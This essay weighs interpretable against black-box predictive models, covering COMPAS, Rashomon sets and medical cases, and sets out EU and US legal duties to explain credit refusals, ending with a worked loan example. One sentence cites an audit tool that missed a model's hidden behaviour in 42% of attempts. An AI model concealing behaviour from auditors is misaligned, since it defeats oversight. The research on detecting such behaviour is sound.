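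Whether inspection helps seems to depend mostly on what the explanation can reveal. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves, the explanation highlighted the snow that the model was wrongly relying on, and most students who had trusted the model stopped doing so. The apartment model's weights also contained its error, but to see it people had to combine the weight for bathrooms with the number of bedrooms, and many didn't think of this until a warning pointed out the unusual layout. A heatmap on an X-ray may not contain the error at all. Better training could help people spot errors like the apartment model's, but a clinician with a heatmap may need a different tool.

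### From inspectable to safer

A model's faults can be easy for an investigator to find but hard for a user to correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the problem with bathrooms by reading the weights, then designed an apartment to expose it. Their participants saw the same weights and mostly missed the problem. The researchers had time, could invent inputs, and were looking only for faults, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

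There is therefore much more reason to think inspection makes a model safer when somebody inspects it before release, or after a complaint, and can change or withdraw it. Caruana's team could delete the effect of asthma once they had seen it, and every later patient would have benefited, whether or not the doctor on duty understood the graph. Most of the experiments give little reason to expect the same safety from a busy official who has to catch each mistake from an explanation on the screen. Even investigators succeed less often than publications suggest, because people rarely write about faults they failed to find. Sheshadri and colleagues did count the failures, and their best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of attempts.

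Users can still get better support than an explanation alone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's workings until they ask to see them. Their experiments provide some evidence for the first two. But the researchers had designed the unusual apartments, so they knew when to show the warning. A parole board would need a program to identify unusual prisoners, and someone would have to test how many it misses.

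## How much explanation high-stakes models need

Showing explanations to officials does little to improve their decisions, so requiring an explanation for every high-stakes model needs some other justification. Rudin thinks models used for decisions about parole, credit and medical care should be interpretable. Others think good test results are enough, much as they are for a drug. McCluskey's argument suggests that an opaque model is acceptable if people can inspect it deeply enough for their purpose.

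### COMPAS and the three-rule list

Rudin's best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, the score that ProPublica examined. Calculating it takes more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS, using records from Broward County, Florida, produced three rules instead:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
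3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the county's records, it wrongly predicted arrests about as often as COMPAS did, and missed about as many. CORELS took under a minute to find the list with the best balance of accuracy and length for these data.

Typing errors are also less likely with a short list. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three entries has a 3% chance. Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes determined bail decisions. The comparison slightly overstates the short list's advantage, because a wrong age can reverse its prediction, while one wrong entry among 130 may change very little. But a defendant can check three facts in a minute and see whether correcting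 one would change the result.

The match with COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Its documentation suggests that it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. The comparison shows that a long, secret questionnaire may predict no better than three rules. Rudin relies on other results for the wider claim that interpretable models are rarely less accurate than black boxes. Studies have found standard and interpretable machine learning about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, under many definitions of it. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default, and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won a prize. Interpretable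 models did as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

Rudin's interest in simple models began with New York's power grid. As Scallan (2026) reports in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Rudin, a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. Engineers could read the simple models that replaced it, and they helped find mistakes in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes. On a fixed dataset, the methods' accuracy had differed by at most 1%, so much of the gain must have come from better data. Someone could have trained a network on the corrected data, but the most accurate predictors Rudin's team found were sparse models.

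### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin explains these results with Rashomon sets, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ lowest achievable error + ε

where ε is some small margin. These models can work in quite different ways and disagree about individual people. Two models that are each right about 70% of prisoners could in theory disagree about 60% of them, if they never made the same mistake.

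Noise in the data makes the set of good models larger. Whether someone gets arrested depends partly on luck, such as whether a police car passes, and no file on a prisoner records that. Suppose a complex model has a true accuracy of 71% and a simple one 70%. In a test on 1,000 cases, each result has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the test can't reliably show which model is better. Rudin told Scallan that several proofs now show why simple models perform as well as complex ones on noisy data under very general conditions. A large set of good models will often include a simple one, but it doesn't have to, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

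*Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a quick way to judge whether an interpretable model is worth looking for. An analyst trains several kinds of model on the same data, and if many of them are about equally accurate, an interpretable one may be too. One reader, who was estimating the fire risk of individual electricity poles, found that logistic regression did as well as the complex models they had tried first. The reader planned to recommend it but expected resistance from colleagues.

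Rashomon sets also limit what an explanation can establish. One good model may rely heavily on a prisoner's age, while an equally good one ignores it. If the parole board uses the model that relies on age, a prisoner can learn from an accurate explanation that his age counted against him, but not why the board chose that model. Examining the whole set shows which facts every good model must use. Rudin adds that people can search the set for models that meet further conditions, such as fairness.

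### Images and language

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, where inputs such as age or number of arrests are meaningful on their own, unlike single pixels in an image. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define.

Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a new photo with parts of training photos. Such a network might identify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training photos. The score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so a person can see how much each comparison counted. The networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. But ordinary layers still calculate the similarities, so a person can't easily follow why two patches of feathers count as alike. Interpretable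 models are even harder to build for language. A rule list can predict an arrest, but nobody knows how to write one that summarises a patient's notes as well as a language model does.

Even for medical records, Caruana is less optimistic than Rudin. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he says that more accurate models are usually harder to understand. The additive model for pneumonia patients was meant to narrow the accuracy gap between intelligible models and the most accurate ones, and it closed most of that gap.

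People can measure the accuracy gap between black boxes and interpretable models on each task instead of arguing about it in general. Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. A stronger version would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model were equally accurate. Neither rule would settle what to do when the black box is clearly more accurate.

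### Testing instead of understanding

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had defended a similar view in a public discussion that NeurIPS lists as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). By one viewer's account of the recording, LeCun mainly argued that testing matters most in the end. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and new drugs go through trials in stages. Caruana answered that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results, and gave the asthma patients as an example. LeCun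 conceded only that testing has to be careful.

The philosopher Alex London develops the comparison with medicine further. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his example of lithium, which doctors have used for half a century to stabilise mood without being certain why it works. London also argues that doctors have harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless good evidence shows that their benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

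London still argues that hospitals should use a model only for the specific task on which it has proved accurate, and only after trials that compare it with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. London also wants developers to test the model on several datasets, look for the conditions in which it fails, and keep checking it once it is in use.

A developer of explainable models has argued on an online forum that many useful models may have no explanation worth the effort. A model might recommend that a bank lend a customer at most $14,200, based on everything the bank knows about him and the histories of millions of other borrowers, with no single fact deciding the figure. The evidence for the Higgs boson is just as hard for outsiders to follow, but the public accepts it because thousands of specialists say they understand it and physics produces things that work. The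 developer doubts that anyone would spend months learning to understand something like the best price for a new sparkling water. If so, a bank may have nobody who can check its model the way physicists check each other's work, which weakens the comparison.

The developer also imagines a program that detects cancer from two protein clusters. One looks harmless but is a very slightly better sign of cancer than the other, which looks frightening. People who inspected the program might want it to give more weight to the frightening cluster, which would make it less accurate. A reader replied that some people would dislike the explanation, but the program is still explainable, since anyone can see which clusters it uses and how well each predicts cancer.

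### What a good average can hide

Hinton's question assumes that the 90% cure rate applies to the patient who is choosing. Suppose the AI surgeon cures 93% of patients with a common type of tumour but only 33% of those with a rare type, while the human surgeon cures 80% of both. If 5% of the patients in the trial had the rare type, the AI surgeon's overall rate would be 90%. At a hospital where half the patients have the rare type, it would be 63%. Separate results for each tumour type would reveal the problem without any explanation of how the AI works, but only if somebody had thought to record the type. Understanding a model can show people which separate results to ask for.

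Rudin gives a real example of a similar risk. A neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" on some images, which described the X-ray machine. Such a model can become much less accurate at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin says that an interpretable model, or even a separate explanation, would have exposed the problem. But the researchers noticed it in an ordinary neural network, so the case supports inspection as well as interpretable models.

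Drug trials also provide stronger evidence than developers have for most predictive models. A trial assigns treatments at random and records what happens to people in both groups. A parole model is trained on the records of prisoners whom earlier boards released, and nobody can check its predictions for those who stay in prison. The records show arrests rather than crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, a model can predict arrests accurately and still exaggerate how many crimes the people there commit. A larger test on the same kind of records wouldn't reveal the exaggeration.

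An accurate model does not necessarily do patients the most good either. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, reverses London's charge, suggesting that preferring accurate black boxes to more interpretable systems could itself be a lethal prejudice. This could be true if doctors made better use of a model they understood. The experiments on users give little support for that so far, but a trial that measured patients' health could settle it. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* adds that medicine involves relations between people as well as cures. An opaque model may leave patients without answers to important questions about their treatment, a loss that accuracy scores don't measure.

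### Matching the inspection to the purpose

How much inspection is enough depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* quotes the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, who accepts black boxes where a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, as in targeted advertising. For parole or surgery, the amount of inspection needed also depends on what people want to do with the information.

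| Purpose | What people need | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | The model, its training data and permission to run new cases | Outcomes that nobody recorded |
| Contesting a decision | The facts used, and a way to see what correcting them would change | A good reason for using those facts |
| Assigning responsibility | A record of who chose the data and the goal, and who entered the facts | A penalty that reaches those people |
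| Adding outside facts | A list of what the model already counts, and how much | The right weight for the new fact |

Finding faults requires the deepest access, but only a few people need it. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concludes that full transparency is at present feasible only for oversight bodies, and normally inadvisable for the general public. An interpretable model makes an overseer's work easier. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of work by Caruana's group, describes using additive models to show what a model has learned from race or gender, so that developers can remove the bias before release. With a neural network, an overseer would have to rerun the network many times with a person's race changed in the file, and would still have to look for other facts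 that stand in for race.

A borrower who wants to contest a refusal needs less information but has more reason to distrust it. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) describes a talk that distinguished cases where everyone wants an accurate explanation from cases where giving one goes against the explainer's interests. A company that refuses a loan has little reason to reveal the true grounds, because applicants could then change just enough to get a different answer. The speaker saw little value in trying to guarantee good explanations in such cases. An independent body that could rerun the model would not have to rely on the company's account. Rudin thinks people can exploit a score mainly when it is badly designed. If paying off a debt improves someone's credit score, it should also make them a better risk.

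Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that requiring someone to justify a decision helps people contest it more than opening up the algorithm's inner workings does. For example, a borrower could know exactly how a model used her postcode and still object that her postcode shouldn't count.

Responsibility depends mostly on records outside the model. If a typing error keeps someone in prison, tracing every activation won't identify who made the error. Rudin also points out that a company can profit from a risk score without suffering when the score is wrong, and compares such companies to the agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

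The case for interpretable models is stronger when people have to combine the output with facts the model doesn't have. Rudin shows a scorecard, learned from data, for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It has five lines, including one point for being 18 to 24 at release and one for two or more earlier arrests. A total of 1 means a risk of 50.0%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. A judge can see immediately that the card ignores how serious the current crime was. COMPAS also ignores this and leaves judges to account for it, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

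But judges could learn the same thing about COMPAS from a published list of its inputs, and even the scorecard doesn't show how far to adjust the risk estimate. Suppose a prisoner has recovered from the addiction that led to his earlier arrests. The scorecard doesn't include addiction, but it counts his arrests, which already reflect some of the addiction's effect. Judges would need data on similar prisoners to know how much to subtract.

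Doctors face the same difficulty when they disagree with a model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) distinguishes resolving such disagreements from detecting bias. Tests on many patients can reveal bias, but a doctor who disagrees about one patient has to find out whether the model used information she overlooked or lacks information she has.

Inspection can serve all these purposes to some extent if people have access to the model, which outsiders don't have for COMPAS.

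### Human deciders as the standard

These demands may hold models to a higher standard than the people they replace. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports that Peter Norvig, Google's research director, told a Sydney audience in 2017 that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that this explanation may not be the true one. *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (Peng, 2017) finds this much reasonable and notes that fields such as behavioural economics study how people make decisions. Researchers in those fields run experiments rather than simply taking people's word for it, and an inspector can do the same with a model.

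The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published evidence for Norvig's point in 1977. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% preferred the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a later experiment on choice blindness. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the other one. Most didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

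Some explanations are more reliable. A reader of *Not being able to say why you see a 2* cites research from 1980 which found that people's reports go wrong when they are asked about information they never paid attention to, because they have to infer the answer instead of remembering it. A judge who worked through a list of factors should therefore explain a decision better than a shopper choosing between stockings, although something not on the list may also have influenced the judge.

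In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. They cite a committee of Britain's House of Lords that opposed using AI for decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation. Judges can't describe the processes in their brains, so they name the considerations that mattered most, and appeal courts rarely overturn their view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues want similar explanations from models. A car insurer, for example, could tell a driver how much age, experience and night-time trips counted, or that driving less at night would have earned the cheapest rate. But a list of how much each factor counted can misrepresent how the model would respond to a change, as Bilodeau and colleagues showed for SHAP.

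Zerilli and colleagues think sensitive decisions such as parole need regular independent checks, whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept a stricter standard for AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. One weakness of the argument is that people may not be transparent enough either. If judges can't say what influenced them, this could be a reason to demand better evidence about both judges and models. The comparison also supports using a model only if the model decides at least as well as the people it replaces. A British Psychological Society article makes a similar point about research on how people overestimate their understanding of human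 decision-makers. The researchers warn against demanding more transparency from "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms", and the article replies that someone first has to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

Hinton has also pointed out that people can't explain exactly how they recognise the digit 2. *Not being able to say why you see a 2* quotes the reply that models are abstractions, which people can understand even when they can't understand the reality behind them. That reply works well for a scorecard. The post argues that it probably helps less with a deep network, because each unit is a simple abstraction, but understanding one explains little about the whole.

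### The judges and their meal breaks

McCluskey's claim that judges do worse than networks relied on a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues of over 1,000 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Overall, they granted about 36%. If they had granted 65% throughout, they would have approved another 29 requests in every 100. That is 45% of the 64 they refused, which may be how McCluskey arrived at "nearly 50%".

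This calculation assumes that the order of cases is random, and critics found that it wasn't. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that planning by judges could explain much of the pattern. Granting a request took longer than refusing one, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short ones that end in refusal. Hunger may still have some effect, but the study can't support a figure of nearly 50%.

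The dispute resembles the one over COMPAS and race. In both, outsiders inferred a cause from a pattern in the decisions, although a related factor could have produced the same pattern. An investigator could rule out an effect of timing on a model by running the same file at different times of day. That test would not work on a judge, who would remember the case when hearing it again after lunch.

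### Holding someone to account

People can question a judge as well as study the judge's decisions, and Peters argues that giving reasons affects how people behave afterwards. In a follow-up to the experiment with faces, people who saw the same pair again tended to choose the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, researchers led people to believe they had supported a political position they had opposed. Many then defended it, and their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience can also expect criticism if she then hires someone equally inexperienced. LIME can give a reason for a network's decision, but this doesn't make the network follow that reason next time.

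Peters claims only that sticking to their stated reasons makes people more transparent than AI in some cases. It also helps future applicants more than the one already rejected. If the recruiter's real reason was the applicant's accent, sticking to her stated reason in later decisions won't make it true of the earlier one.

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whom Peters discusses, puts more weight on institutions, because legal rules and colleagues can correct for the limits of one person's self-knowledge. Zerilli and colleagues had already pointed out that rights of appeal are limited and that groups can accept poor reasons. They cite a 1978 study in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies.

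Zerilli and colleagues also reject the argument that models need more transparency because they can't be punished. They say that penalties exist because people have motives that can lead them astray, and that a model has no such motives. But the company that sells the model does, and the board that uses it may too. Someone at the board has to be answerable to the prisoner, so they need to be able to correct a mistyped fact, run the model again and overrule it. They can't do this if they receive only a score, even if the formula behind it is simple.

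## What the law requires to be explained

European and American law both require a bank to explain why it refused an applicant, but neither generally requires the bank to use an interpretable model. A lender may therefore use a network that nobody understands as a whole, as long as someone can find out why it turned down a particular applicant and tell her accurately. Some other rules require only testing or oversight.

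| Rule | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | An account of one decision, and a way to contest it | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | An account of one credit assessment, and human review | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that users can interpret, and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
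| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An account of one decision, if no other EU law gives a right to one | Not postponed |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for one refusal | In force |
| US guidance on model risk in banks | Testing, monitoring and oversight | Revised in April 2026, not enforceable |
| Colorado's AI law | The data behind one refusal, and a way to correct them | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

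### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences of the processing for her.

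In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). The ruling removed most of the exemption that the word "solely" might seem to give a bank whose staff sign off on a score from an outside agency.

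### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

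The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency provided nothing more, and Vienna's city council refused to enforce the judgment because it thought the agency had met its obligation. CK then sued to have the judgment enforced.

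The Vienna court that heard this case appointed an expert to help work out what the agency should hand over. The expert wanted CK to receive the personal data behind the score, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also thought she needed a way to check all this, and proposed a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. There was good reason to want a check, because the information CK received showed that she had very good credit, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

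In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated procedure works and of its result in their case. The agency has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used. It must do this concisely and in plain language, however complex the calculation is. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. McCluskey's sum with 1,000 terms would therefore not meet this standard as an explanation to a customer, even if it were exact.

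The Court left the details to the Vienna court rather than adopting the expert's list. It suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. The agency must also explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her. Her separate right of access lets her see her data and check that they are correct.

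The suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the decision makes the duty practical, but it also makes the duty easy to meet with too little information. For example, a white law student in Wachter and colleagues' study could have received a counterfactual that mentioned only his exam score, although the network also used race.

Companies can't withhold an explanation simply by calling it a trade secret. If the agency believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK gets to see. Austrian law had ruled out access, as a general rule, whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this because the interests must be weighed case by case.

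American courts have accepted more secrecy. Górski cites *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), which concerned the use of COMPAS in criminal justice. The court accepted the company's proprietary interest as a sufficient reason not to explain the score, because the decision had a separate rationale. A defendant in that position can dispute the judge's reasons but can't find out whether the score was wrong.

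### Newer European rules

For loans, the more important text is Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). It covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Górski complains that nobody knows exactly what "logic" means here. It could mean a list of the data used, the general weight of each factor, or the reasons for a particular result.

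The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them, such as banks, can interpret their output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits and override it. Neither article restricts the type of model, and Górski notes that they mainly cover the developer's duties to the bank rather than the bank's duties to its customer.

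These two duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

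Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects her. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the timetable postpones most of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so until December 2027 there is room to dispute which systems Article 86 covers. This hardly matters for consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that it gives way to the Consumer Credit Directive.

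### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled anyone refused credit by an American lender to a statement of specific reasons. A federal rule called Regulation B requires the statement to give the principal reasons, and a lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons have to be factors the lender "actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

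The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to opaque models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, lenders must be able to validate them, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". Of these texts, this came closest to requiring an interpretable model, but only for lenders who can't otherwise give accurate reasons.

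In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew this circular along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says the agency is reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But the CFPB is now less likely to act against a lender that sends vague or inaccurate reasons.

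Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. One removes the regulation's support for claims that a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than others, known as disparate impact. A borrower can still learn that a factor counted against her, but she has a weaker basis for arguing that it is unfair to people of her race or sex. Two organisations have challenged the changes in court, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

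Colorado will go further on data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in the state must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI denies someone a loan, the bank must show them all the data it used and let them correct mistakes.

### Supervising the models of banks

Bank supervisors are concerned instead with whether a bank's models work. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced joint guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance replaces a 2011 version and covers testing, validation, monitoring, and who in the bank is responsible for what. Validation includes checking that a model is conceptually sound and comparing its predictions with what happened. This is close to what London wants for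 medical AI, except that the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank for ignoring it. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly.

The OCC has since issued a supervisory framework for AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected in November 2026 that the framework fails to address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Evan LeFlore, a director at Better Markets, questioned whether a bank's processes can be credible if it can't explain its model's refusals. Lenders must already give applicants specific reasons, so the group is in effect asking for someone to check those reasons. It also wants independent audits of lending models.

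### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model calculates

score = 50 + (income − 30) − 8m − 6mn

where income is in thousands of euros or dollars, m is the number of missed payments on record, and n is 1 for someone who has been in her job for less than a year and 0 for everyone else. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and a new job scores 46, and the bank refuses. Any one of three changes would have got her the loan.

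| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | 60 |
| At least a year in the job | 52 |
| Income of 44,000 | 50 |

An American lender would send her a short list of reasons, such as "missed payment on your credit record" and "length of employment". It would not have to mention the 50-point threshold or the fact that a new job counts only against people who have missed a payment. If the lender used a credit score from an outside agency, it must also disclose that score and up to four or five factors that lowered it. The lender can't give those factors in place of its own reasons.

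A European bank would have to do more for her. It would have to tell her in plain language which facts it used, how they led to the refusal and what part the automated score played. The table would be a good start, since it shows how different data would have changed the result. If she asked, an employee would have to hear her side and review the decision.

If the model were a network with no readable formula, the bank could still get these answers from a local approximation. LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood would give her 1 point for each extra thousand of income, −14 for the missed payment and −6 for the new job. Each figure is right if only that fact changes. But if she had both a clean record and a settled job, the approximation would predict 66, and the model would give 60. That error makes no difference here, but it might if the bank used the approximation to advise her on several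 changes at once.

SHAP is riskier for the American notice. If she is compared with an applicant who earns 45,000 and has a clean record and a settled job, SHAP assigns −11 to her missed payment, −5 to her income and −3 to her new job. A bank that reports only the two largest shares would leave out the job, although a settled job would have got her the loan. Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to omit a principal reason, and she could fairly argue that the job was one. If the comparison applicant earned 40,000 instead, the share for income would be zero, and the bank would report the missed payment and the job. The notice would then give different reasons for the same applicant and the same model.

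A local approximation can therefore supply a first draft of the reasons, which the bank should check by changing each fact and running the model again. That takes three runs here, but many more when a model has hundreds of inputs that affect one another, which is when the CFPB's warning about validation matters most. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their general properties fit the AI Act's requirements. The ranking can help a bank choose a method, but the bank still has to check that the reasons are right for this applicant.

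### Reassuring reasons and real ones

Górski thinks that technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful. A customer who is told that her age contributed 40% to a rejection learns little about what to do next. In research that Górski cites, people who saw the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret it. The explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its decision, and the customer cannot tell if it does.

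Górski proposes that the bank justify its decision instead. It would set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and connect them in an argument that the customer or a supervisor could follow. Górski compares the bank to a judge who consults an expert witness, and says the bank shouldn't be able to cite only a score, just as the judge can't write merely that an expert has decided the case.

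Customers would probably find a justification easier to read and dispute than a SHAP chart, but it can be even less faithful, because an employee could write a sensible argument for a refusal that the model had based on something else. In CK's case, the company's account differed so much from its decision that it made her look like a good customer. The European ruling forbids this kind of substitution with the words "actually applied", as do the American rules with "actually considered or scored". These requirements are only useful if someone with access to the model checks the explanation, and the European ruling gives authorities and courts that access when a company claims secrecy.

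Even a crude reason can help someone correct a mistake. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name. The American notice doesn't include the number of points the applicant lost for it, but she can dispute the record without knowing that. With the correct data, she scores 60 and gets the loan. The US Senate had this use in mind when it considered the notice requirement in 1976, and the European Court likewise ties the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision.

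This defence works best when the mistake is in the data. An applicant who can see everything the bank held about her, as the GDPR allows and Colorado soon will, can find the wrongly recorded missed payment even if the explanation left it out. If her data are correct and she objects to how the bank used them, she depends on the explanation being true. The Consumer Credit Directive requires banks to assess people on relevant information about their finances, so she would have a good case if the model had marked her down for who her friends are, but she can only make it if the bank tells her that this was the reason. If the bank cites her income instead, her appeal will address the wrong reason.
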